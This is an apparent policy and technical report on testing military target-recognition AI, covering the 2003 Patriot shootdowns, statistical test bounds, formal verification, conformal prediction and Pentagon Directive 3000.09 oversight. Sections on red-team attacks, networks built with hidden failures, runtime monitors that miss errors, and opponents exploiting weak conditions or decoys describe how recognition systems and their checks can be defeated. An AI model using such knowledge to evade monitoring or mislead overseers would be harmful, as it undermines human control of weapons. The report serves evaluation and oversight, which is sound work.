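The more accurate the software, the fewer right answers a reviewer can overrule without increasing the total number of errors. However, the table weights all errors equally. A commander may accept missing several real launchers to avoid one attack on a civilian lorry, in which case a suspicious reviewer is still useful even if total errors rise.

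The 80% is also an average over easy and hard cases. A reviewer might catch nearly every barn that the software calls a launcher but almost no convincing decoys. In an area full of decoys, the same reviewer would catch a much smaller share of the errors.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. A Patriot battery uses radar and guided missiles to defend against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its software classified objects mainly by how they flew, using criteria that people had programmed rather than learned computer vision, so the shootdowns are evidence about how people work with automation, not about image recognition.

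The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the British inquiry. A symbol on the battery's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at the battery's crew. The crew sent a query through identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system in which friendly aircraft reply with a code, and received no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

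The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in the power supply, that its crew didn't know about. The battery could have checked a second, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded it. The inquiry also found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

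Hawley (2017), an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* how commanders then tried to add a human check. They put the launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before a launch, but left the software in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it. When electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. The first available launcher fired automatically and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

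The crew that fired on the Tornado trusted a wrong classification, but nobody chose to fire at the F/A-18. The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. A human check offers little protection if the person making it does not realise that their next order will launch a missile.

#### Rare errors, many friendly aircraft

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the invasion. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were against allied aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, put the number of coalition flights at 41,000, so Patriot units mistakenly shot down about one flight in 20,000. The share of wrong engagements was still high because real targets were so rare compared with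 coalition flights.

The low base rate also made the crew's task harder. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Training consisted largely of routine drills, which did little to prepare crews for the minute of panic.

#### How much was automation bias?

Hawley considers automation bias part of the explanation but traces it to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects, but the developers did not fully correct the problem and the crews' training did not cover it. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions and, in Hawley's account, had taught the crews to trust the system.

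Other explanations give the operators' psychology a smaller role. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases to support a theory that blames flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says the automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the Tornado's loss, but that other systems might have prevented it if they had worked.

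*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes people who favour a system's output "even in the face of contradictory information". The Tornado shootdown is not a clear example of this bias, because the Patriot crew had little information that contradicted the symbol, and the missing IFF reply seemed to confirm it. Better training might have made them wait, but waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a missile.

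Operators can also cause deaths by distrusting a system that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Telling operators to be more sceptical would therefore prevent some errors but cause others.

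The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot's operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It acknowledged that Patriot would need to operate largely automatically during a heavy missile attack. Hawley also thinks engagements with ballistic missiles are too fast and complex for people to control each step. A pilot deciding whether to attack a parked launcher will often have more time than a Patriot crew, so the case for automatic action is much weaker.

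### Are two better than one?

A person and a machine, like two sensors, can do better together than either alone if they make different mistakes. Suppose the software and a pilot each decide whether vehicles are launchers or lorries, and the software is wrong in 10% of cases and the pilot in 20%. If their errors are unrelated, they agree in 74% of cases and are both wrong in 2%, so only 2.7% of the answers they agree on are wrong. A pilot who attacks only when both classify the vehicle as a launcher will usually make far fewer mistakes than one who relies on either judgement alone.

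The drawback is that the two disagree in 26% of cases. Always accepting the software's answer in these cases brings the total error rate back to 10%, the same as without a pilot, while always accepting the pilot's brings it to 20%. To do better, the pilot needs another source of information to help show which answer is right, or enough time to look again.

The benefit disappears if the pilot makes the same mistakes as the software. If the pilot is wrong whenever the software is wrong, and also in another 10% of cases, the two agree 90% of the time and 11% of the agreed answers are wrong. Agreement is then slightly less reliable than the software alone. Errors could coincide if the pilot looks at the same poor radar image or just accepts the software's answer. Asking the pilot to judge the image before seeing that answer would make the two judgements more independent, but it takes time and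 the pilot no longer has a cue to help find the target.

Agarwal and colleagues found a different arrangement best for fact-checking. The AI decides the cases it is confident about, and people decide the rest with its prediction shown to them. This saves human effort, but a wrong verdict on a news story is much less serious than an attack on the wrong vehicle. The arrangement also depends on the AI's confidence being well calibrated.

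The crew that shot down the Tornado had little outside information to check the software against. The British inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly, even without a working IFF, with a better picture of the surrounding airspace. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had about a minute to decide.

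## How much testing would show that a system is reliable?

A crew with a minute to decide has to rely on tests that others ran months earlier. Even a test with no errors is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds. A system that makes an error once in 200 trials on average has about a 61% chance of getting through 100 trials without one.

### What a test without errors shows

Suppose the trials are independent, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in another more likely. If the system's true error rate is p, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. Engineers look for the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%. This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate, because a system with a higher rate would have made at least one error more than 95% of the time:

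upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

A system that makes no errors in 100 trials could still have a true error rate of about 3%. At 95% confidence, it takes 299 trials without an error to show that the rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. If the system makes one error, showing that the rate is below 1% takes 473 trials in total, and with two errors it takes 628.

A good system can easily fail a test that allows no errors. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without an error. To have a 90% chance of passing, it needs a true error rate of about 0.035%. So developers must either build a system far better than the requirement or run a longer test that allows a few errors.

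The same reasoning applies to the number of false alarms per square kilometre. A search of 150 square kilometres without a false alarm would show a rate below 0.02. Lincoln Laboratory's 1997 system raised three false alarms in 30 square kilometres, a rate of 0.1, but the 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.29. A search of 100 square kilometres of similar ground could therefore produce between 2 and 29 false alarms on average.

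### Why 300 images may count as one trial

An aircraft that circles a parked truck can record 300 images in a few minutes, but they are not 300 independent trials. Images from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, so if the software gets one wrong, it will probably get the next one wrong too. With n images in total, m images of each vehicle and a correlation ρ between errors on the same vehicle, the number of independent trials they are worth is roughly

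n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Three hundred images of one truck provide about as much information as one independent trial if the results have a correlation of 0.9. Thirty images of each of ten trucks, with a correlation of 0.5 between results for the same truck, provide about as much as 19 independent trials. If the system made no errors on the images of the ten trucks, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 14%, compared with 1% for 300 independent trials.

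The results of Shaya's experiment with incomplete training data depended heavily on the choice of vehicles. In another version, which used 45 degrees instead of 60 as the second angle, the network correctly identified an average of 28.7% of the images of the ten types it had been trained on only from 15 degrees. Repeating the training changed this average by only about one percentage point, but individual runs ranged from 18.5% to 40.5%, mostly depending on which ten types were missing from the 45-degree training data. Each run tested roughly 1,900 images of the missing types, so if the images had been independent, chance would account for only about two points either way. More images of the same ten types would not have narrowed the range. To predict how the system would do on a new launcher, the testers would need more types of vehicle.

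The standard MSTAR test has the same weakness. Its 3,203 images show only 14 vehicles, so they are closer to 14 trials than to 3,203 for estimating how a system would do on another vehicle.

### Covering the conditions

Error rates also differ between conditions. Suppose testers choose five factors (viewing angle, surroundings, season, concealment and the vehicle's configuration) and three levels of each, such as bare ground, grass and snow for the season. This gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Showing an error rate below 1% in each would take 243 × 299 = 72,657 independent trials without an error. At one trial an hour, day and night, this would take more than eight years. Even then, if the true error rate were 1% in every combination, about 12 of the 243 would pass by chance.

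A designed experiment tests a balanced selection of the combinations. One well-known design needs only 27 of the 243, and any two conditions from different factors, such as snow and a steep angle, occur together in three of them. At 299 trials per combination, the total falls to 8,073. A smaller version spreads about 300 trials over the design, which puts about 100 of them in snow. If none of those 100 produced an error, the error rate in snow would be below about 3%, averaged over the other conditions in the design.

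Testing fewer combinations relies on the assumption that failures come from one factor or from two acting together. A design with 27 combinations cannot include every combination of three levels, so it could miss a failure that occurs only with snow, a steep angle and a camouflage net. Equal changes in a factor can also have unequal effects. The network Shaya tested was 71.0% accurate when trained at 30 degrees and tested at 45, but only 41.6% accurate when trained at 45 degrees and tested at 60. It makes sense to start with a balanced design and then run the remaining trials near the conditions that produced errors.

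### When the conditions, the opponent or the software change

A test measures a system's error rate for the mix of conditions in the test. Trials in a desert can't put a bound on the error rate in a snowy forest, however many are run, because calculating a bound assumes that future images come from the same source as the tested ones. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, considers this a general problem for the Pentagon. Some programmes have excellent measures of their own, but commanders need to predict how an algorithm will perform in the next operation. Kuntz finds no sign that the Pentagon is systematically developing tools for that.

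An opponent who can choose the conditions makes the problem worse. If a system always fails in one of the 243 combinations and never in the others, its average error rate across them is 0.4%, and it has a 29% chance of getting through 299 randomly chosen trials without an error. That average applies only if nobody seeks out the weak combination. An opponent who discovers it can use it every time, and the air force then faces an error rate of 100%.

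A retrained system has to be tested again because retraining changes weights throughout the network. The new version may recognise tanks in snow but begin to confuse two kinds of lorry it used to tell apart. Engineers can quickly run it on stored test images. One compressed radar network on a small chip takes 3.3 milliseconds per image, or about four minutes for 72,657 images. But stored images cannot show how well the new version works in the conditions that prompted the retraining. Testing that requires new images, which somebody has to collect, label and keep out of the training set. Lockheed Martin retrained its F-35 model within minutes between flights, which leaves no time to collect and label new test images.

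Reusing the same test images also weakens them as evidence. A version with a true error rate of 1.5% has about a 1% chance of getting through 299 trials without an error. If developers try 20 such versions and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 20%. The developers would choose that version, although it is no better than the rest.

### Testing on simulated scenes

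Simulation removes the limit on the number of trials. A computer can place a launcher in 100,000 generated scenes, and if the system makes no errors, the upper bound on its error rate in simulation is 0.003%. Running more simulated trials makes this figure more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the error rate on real images.

In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) trained two networks on 11,546 synthetic images to detect runways from the air. On other synthetic images, the networks scored a mean average precision of 99.5% and 99.0%. On a test set that also contained real photographs, the first network scored 96.9% and the second 98.1%. The drops were small, but the ranking reversed, so a developer who relied on the synthetic scores would have chosen the network that did worse on the mixed set. Scores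 on the real photographs alone may be even lower.

The difference is probably larger for radar. *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) calls the discrepancy between simulated and measured images in the SAMPLE data set "substantial" and uses the data set to test networks on unfamiliar data. Simulation is therefore most useful for finding weak spots. If a system fails in simulated snow at 60 degrees, engineers have good reason to flight-test it in those conditions. They learn little from a simulated success until they have checked that simulated and measured scenes produce similar errors.

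### Attack by a test team

Having a test team play the opponent and look for failures is much more efficient than waiting for them to turn up. In the example with one weak combination out of 243, a team that tried each combination once would be certain to find it. DARPA's SABER programme is building such a team for military systems, and developers can use the attacks it finds for adversarial training.

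If the team finds no failures, that shows only that it did not find any with the knowledge and time it had. Researchers have demonstrated this limit by building networks with hidden failures. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test containing networks that give a wrong answer after certain small changes to the input, which standard attack programs have difficulty finding. A team's report is therefore more informative if it states how long the team searched, what it knew about the network and which changes to the input it was allowed to make.

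### Formal verification

A formal verifier tries to prove that no failure exists within stated limits. The usual property for an image x with correct class y is

for every image x′ with |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for all pixels i, the network's answer is y

A proof covers every allowed change at once, including changes no attacker has thought of. Suppose the network in the earlier example computes scores for "launcher" and "tank" by multiplying each of 16,384 pixels by 0.01 or −0.01, with different signs for the two scores. If no pixel changes by more than 1/255, neither score can change by more than 16,384 × 0.01 / 255 = 0.64. A launcher that scores 4 against 2 for the tank therefore stays ahead by at least 0.7, which completes the proof. If pixels can change by up to 8/255, each score can move by up to about 5, and the proof fails.

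Real networks have many layers, and most contain neurons that pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero. If the allowed changes to the input could make the number either positive or negative, the verifier has to consider both cases. Thirty such neurons can produce more than a billion cases. Modern verifiers first compute quick bounds, as in the example, and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

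The 2026 competition tested how well verification works for images, using networks that developers had trained to be easy to verify. The strongest verifier, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 photographs per network.

| Photographs | Largest change per pixel | Correct without changes | Proved correct under all allowed changes | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, 32 × 32 pixels | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
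| 10 classes, 32 × 32 pixels | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 200 classes, 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

In the first of these tests, a wider network was correct slightly more often on unchanged photographs (85.4%), but the verifier proved fewer of its answers (60.3%) and left 14.3% undecided. The photographs are much smaller than an MSTAR patch and show everyday objects, so the percentages do not apply to radar.

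The maximum size of a network that can be verified is in dispute. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) states that verification becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons because the worst-case computing time grows very rapidly. Yet the verifier settled most cases for the image networks in the table, which have far more neurons than that. The limit depends on the number of neurons, the network's training and the size of the changes. *Bounding the Black Box* also points out that this verification needs complete access to the network's design and weights, which an air force that buys its software may not have.

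Verifiers also contain bugs. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, settled 2,637 cases correctly but had 94 results that were wrong or lacked the required counterexample. The winner had one such result and 3,164 correct ones. Ladner and colleagues add that most proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers, which can change an answer near the boundary between two classes. Engineers should therefore verify the compressed network that will run on the aircraft, not the original.

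#### Changes that matter to a pilot

A limit on how much each pixel can change is easy to specify, but it does not describe how an image changes when an aircraft moves. Durand, Gariel and colleagues verified networks against camera movements in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026). They calculated how each pixel changes as the camera shifts or turns, bounded that change with straight lines, and gave these bounds to a verifier.

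One of their networks reports whether a runway is visible in an aerial image. The verifier could guarantee that the network's answer would stay correct for only 16% of the test images when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres, and for 1% when it rotated by up to one degree. An aircraft landing at 70 metres per second covers 10 centimetres in less than two thousandths of a second. The network may well have been right on many of the remaining images, since the verifier can fail to prove an answer that is correct. Its developers had also not trained it for robustness. The method assumes a flat scene in which nothing blocks the view. Both assumptions suit a runway, but neither holds for a launcher among trees, with layover and shadow.

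Verification can prove that small changes to an input do not alter an answer, but it cannot prove that a new image shows a launcher, because nobody can define a launcher mathematically in terms of pixels. Verification works best when the inputs have a clear physical meaning. ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions, uses networks with 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation. Engineers could therefore write ten rules for its advice and check them over large ranges of situations.

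### Recognising the unfamiliar

If nobody can test every condition, the system should at least detect when it encounters a new one. The simplest method is to flag answers with low confidence, but a network can be most confident about kinds of objects that were not in its training data. For example, a network might describe each object by two numbers, using the first as its score for "launcher" and the second as its score for "tank". Typical launchers lie near (2, 0) and get a confidence of 88%. The network would label a crane at (6, 0) a launcher with 99.8% confidence, although the crane is nothing like the launchers in the training set.

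Measuring distance avoids this. The software stores the average description μ_k of each class k and computes

distance = the smallest value of ‖z − μ_k‖ over all classes k

where z is the description of the new object. The typical launcher has a distance of about zero and the crane a distance of 4, so a limit of 2 would catch it. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026) compares confidence, distance and two other scores on radar images of ships. It argues that distances are more reliable because nobody trained the boundary between the known classes to represent anything else. A related score measures the distance from the centre of all the training images, which can reveal a new sensor or region even if the ship is of a known type.

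Developers can also train the network on confusers, which are vehicles that resemble targets but are not on the target list. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (2025) describes a method that pushes the network's descriptions of confusers towards zero and its descriptions of targets away from zero. In the example, the network would learn to place the crane near (0, 0), where neither class has a high score.

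Either method can fail on an object whose description resembles a launcher's. In *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024), networks learned five of the ten MSTAR vehicle types and had to treat the rest as unknown. How well the confidence scores separated known from unknown vehicles depended heavily on which types were unknown, and according to the study, good results on one set do not guarantee similar results on another. Showing that the software rejects cranes and lorries therefore does not show that it would notice a new missile launcher. Testing the warning properly takes many unfamiliar types, for the same reason that testing recognition takes many vehicles.

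A network can also misidentify a known type when it appears from a new angle. In Shaya's experiment, the network mistook the ten types with missing angles for one of the other 30 types in 26.4% of images when the gap was 15 degrees and in 68.7% when it was 30 degrees.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible classes instead of one answer, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. It works with any classifier and needs a calibration set, a collection of labelled images that developers did not use for training. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, sets out the procedure:

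1. For each of the n calibration images, compute the score 1 − (confidence in the correct class).
2. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable share of misses. Call it q.
3. For a new image, report every class with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

With 99 calibration images and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.70, the system reports every class with a confidence of at least 30%. If it assigned a vehicle 60% confidence for launcher, 35% for fuel lorry and 5% for tank, it would report "launcher or fuel lorry", and the pilot would know the identification is uncertain.

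The guarantee follows from counting. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the confidence figures are poorly calibrated, though poor figures make the sets larger. It requires only that the images are exchangeable, meaning that the new image could just as well have been one of the calibration images.

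Two studies from 2025 tested the method on aerial images. Pourkamali-Anaraki used drone pictures of seven kinds of event, such as floods and traffic collisions, calibrated the method on only 261 images, and repeated the experiment with 50 random splits of the data. Zouzou and colleagues enlarged the boxes around runways so that a chosen share of them would contain the whole runway.

| Task and method | Target coverage | Measured coverage | Cost |
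|---|---|---|---|
| Events, simple score | 90% | 91% | 1.75 classes per answer |
| Events, score that adds up confidences | 90% | 95% | 2.48 classes per answer |
| Runways, fixed margin | 70% | 77.1% | boxes about 16% larger in each direction |
| Runways, proportional margin | 70% | 73.9% | boxes about 11% larger in each direction |

All four reached the target on average. The event figures are for the smallest of three networks, and the runway figures are the highest and lowest coverage among four versions. The guarantee does not apply to every calibration, and in the worst of the 50 splits the simple score covered only 83%. A 70% target is far too low for landing an aircraft, and a higher one would make the boxes larger.

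An average can hide poor results on hard cases. Suppose 90% of calibration images show vehicles in the open and 10% show vehicles among trees. The sets contain the right class 95% of the time for vehicles in the open and 45% of the time for vehicles among trees, so overall coverage is 90%, as promised. If half of the vehicles in a new area are among trees, coverage falls to 70%. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes how a method calibrated for average coverage falls short in this way on difficult images just as they become more common.

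Developers can calibrate separately for each condition, but the number of labelled images again becomes a problem. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 calibration images per condition, because with fewer, the only predicted set that meets the guarantee is the list of all classes. For 243 conditions, the minimum is 24,057 images. If the new area has a different mix of known conditions, giving more weight to some calibration images can restore the guarantee, as *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) explains. But weighting doesn't help with snow if no calibration images contain it. A launcher type missing from the list of classes can never appear in the predicted set, and an opponent who deliberately parks under trees breaks the assumption of exchangeability.

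### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a separate check that runs during use and warns when the system's answer should not be trusted. It can use the distance score, a large conformal set, disagreement between two sensors, or the gap between the radar's angle and the nearest training angle. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) applies this to landing aircraft, using estimates of prediction uncertainty.

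How much a monitor helps depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of the system's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones.

| | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per 1,000 | 50 | 750 |
| Warnings | 140 | 700 |
| Answers without a warning | 860 | 300 |
| Wrong answers among these | 5 (0.6%) | 75 (25%) |

In familiar conditions, the monitor cuts the error rate among answers without a warning from 5% to 0.6%. In the new conditions, where the system is wrong as often as the Air Force's missile detector was, a quarter of the answers without a warning are still wrong. But a crew that gets warnings on 70% of reports instead of 14% has good reason to ignore the system for the rest of the flight.

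The example assumes that the monitor still catches 90% of errors in the new conditions. Testers would have to show this with new images. A monitor that uses the network's description of the object may fail when the network fails. If the network produces the same description for a crane as for a launcher, the distance score is normal and no warning appears. The angle check avoids this problem because the angle comes from the radar and the aircraft's navigation system.

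### What a useful statement would contain

A pilot learns very little from being told that a system is "97% accurate". Zhou and colleagues propose judging systems by their accuracy, ability to cope with new targets and sensors, robustness to changes and interference, and efficiency. Shaya asks developers to also report accuracy on images with the vehicle removed, which was 63.3% on a random split of ATRNet-STAR. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), civil regulators in Europe and the United States want evidence that a system behaves stably across the whole range of intended conditions, including rare cases.

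For a pilot looking for launchers, a statement could fit in a short table. The figures here are invented, and the 95% intervals assume independent trials, each with a different vehicle or site.

| Part of the statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Software and use | One numbered version, proposing identifications to a pilot |
| Conditions tested | One named radar, 15 to 45 degrees, grass and bare soil, open ground and treelines, with and without nets |
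| Launchers found | 352 of 400, or 88% (84% to 91%) |
| Launchers found in the worst condition, under nets at a treeline | 41 of 50, or 82% (69% to 90%) |
| False alarms | 12 in 600 km², or 0.02 per km² (0.01 to 0.035) |
| Lorries of similar size reported as launchers | 9 of 300, or 3% (1.6% to 5.6%) |
| Outside these conditions | No error rate known; in snow, the monitor gave a warning for 60 of 80 images, or 75% (65% to 83%) |

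A statement that the system is reliable would apply only to the version of the software that was tested, and the developers would have to repeat at least part of the test after retraining. The statement should also specify what a test team tried and whether the team knew the network's weights.

A pilot or mission planner could combine these figures with an estimate of the share of vehicles in the area that are launchers. In an area with 100 launchers and 900 similar lorries, the system would produce about 88 correct reports and 27 false ones, so 77% of its reports would be right. If the error rate for lorries were at the upper end of its interval, there would be 50 false reports, and 64% of all reports would be right. With only 10 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, about 23% would be right even at the measured error rate. The planner could not do this calculation for snow, because there would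 be no error rate to use.

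## Who decides that a system is fit for use, and on what evidence?

Someone has to decide whether a system that finds 88% of launchers and mistakes 3% of similar lorries for launchers is good enough to use in a cockpit. In the United States, that person's seniority depends mainly on whether the software attacks targets by itself or proposes them to a pilot. The main rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

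The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, calls it the world's first such policy and says that many people inside the Pentagon wrongly believed it banned these weapons. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the rules described here are those of 2023.

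### What the directive demands in testing

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls for "rigorous" verification and "realistic" tests. These must give "sufficient confidence" that a system will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, spoofing, decoys and faulty interaction between people and machines. As written, these requirements would rule out a recognition system trained and tested only on uncamouflaged vehicles in a desert.

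But the directive sets no maximum error rate, number of trials or level of statistical confidence. It makes one of the Pentagon's under secretaries responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and it ties the standard of testing to the possible consequences of an unintended attack. This is reasonable, because one number could not suit both a ship's defence against missiles and a fighter's target display. But two officials could look at the same result, say nine lorries out of 300 reported as launchers, and reach opposite decisions without either breaking the rules. The directive describes reducing failures as bringing them "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", without defining what is acceptable.

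The directive also requires testers to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the software with new data and, after initial operational testing, to check that changes have not weakened "critical safety features". These requirements are hard to meet together because the second check takes far longer than the few minutes in which Lockheed Martin retrained its F-35 model. The directive recommends automated tools and simulation wherever feasible, and lets the Pentagon's operational test office decide how much more testing a changed system needs.

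The armed forces must also watch for changes in the environment that call for more testing, such as a move from desert to snow. This rule would help with distribution shift if they applied it strictly.

### Why advice to a pilot escapes the senior review

The directive treats a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets" without further operator input. Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials, including the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve such a system before formal development, and three must approve it again before anyone uses it in operations. They check, among other things, whether the design takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets.

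Semi-autonomous systems, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, do not need this review. The definition includes identifying targets and "cuing potential targets to operators", as long as the operator decides what to attack. The table applies these definitions to five uses of recognition software.

| Use | Likely category | Do the directive's testing rules apply? | Senior review? |
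|---|---|---|---|
| Marking vehicles for analysts in images from an unarmed drone | Outside the directive | No | No |
| Proposing a launcher to a fighter pilot | Semi-autonomous | Yes | No |
| Guiding a missile to the launcher the pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | Yes | No |
| Searching an area and attacking any launcher found there | Autonomous | Yes | Yes |
| Firing at missiles that attack a base unless a person stops it | Autonomous, with an operator supervising | Yes | No |

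The fourth use needs a review because a type of target, such as a particular model of tank, does not count as a target that an operator has selected. The fifth is exempt because such attacks leave little time to respond. A Patriot battery in automatic mode seems to fit that exemption, although one shot down an American F/A-18 in 2003.

A pilot's recognition system must be tested, but the decision to use it stays in the ordinary purchasing process. Its category depends on who formally decides to attack, not on how often that person overrides the system. It therefore gets less scrutiny than a weapon that acts alone, even though it causes as many wrong attacks if pilots under pressure accept every identification.

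The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need". Outsiders have little way to know how the review works in practice. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to tell reporters which weapons had gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

Congress may narrow the gap. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to target selection and mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says this would be a "big change".

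CSIS proposes a different change, which would treat software that selects targets and directs weapons as an autonomous weapon in its own right. This would cover a command system that ordered strikes by itself, but not software that draws a box on a pilot's display, because CSIS keeps the condition that no operator intervenes. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing definitions instead, and warns that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

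### Who does the testing

The developer tests a system first. It knows the software best, but it also wants to sell the system and can choose which results to publish. Next, the armed service buying the system runs its own technical tests. A separate organisation within the service, such as the Air Force's Operational Test and Evaluation Center, then has ordinary crews use the system in realistic conditions.

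The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983, oversees the services' testing. The office approves test plans, watches the tests and sends its own assessment to Congress and the Secretary of Defense, though it mostly does not run the tests itself. By law, a major weapon programme can't enter full production until the office has reported on it.

Recognition software may not get this attention. Under the directive, the office approves operational test plans for major programmes and for others it chooses to oversee. DARPA spent at most about $65 million on TRACE, far below the usual threshold for a major programme. If the same software were part of an aircraft like the F-35, the office would oversee it, but the testers would also have the rest of the aircraft to examine.

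In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior leader. The Pentagon said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The cut leaves fewer people outside the services who can question a test plan or a favourable result, while retraining produces new software versions much faster than before. It does not by itself mean fewer test flights, because the services still run the tests.

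#### Pressure to move faster

Hegseth has called for the Pentagon to adopt AI at "wartime speed", according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that he told senators in spring 2026 that "we absolutely have to stay ahead" and named targeting as one of the uses.

The White House's summary of NSPM-11, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), promises faster adoption and systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* notes that the memorandum requires tests for security and reliability. The memorandum also aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", so its effect will depend largely on which barriers the Pentagon considers unnecessary.

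Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) quoted that phrase in a letter about the 90-day deadline and questioned whether anyone had analysed the risks sufficiently. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and feared that opponents could trigger incidents by manipulating "hastily fielded systems". His worry is plausible given the evidence on decoys, which opponents can use without knowing anything about the software.

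The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is supposed to begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command would have "service-like authorities" and that its mission is to build cheap unmanned systems rapidly and in large numbers. The 2023 directive assigns testing to the existing services, the special operations command and the defence agencies. A revised version would have to specify who tests what the new command buys, and whether they answer to the people trying to meet the command's deadlines.

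### The diagnosis of 2023

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government, had already examined the problem for the Air Force in a 2023 report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force*. They found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing systems that contain AI. It was used to testing a finished product before putting it into service, but the National Academies argued that AI needs testing throughout its life, because both the software and the conditions of use keep changing.

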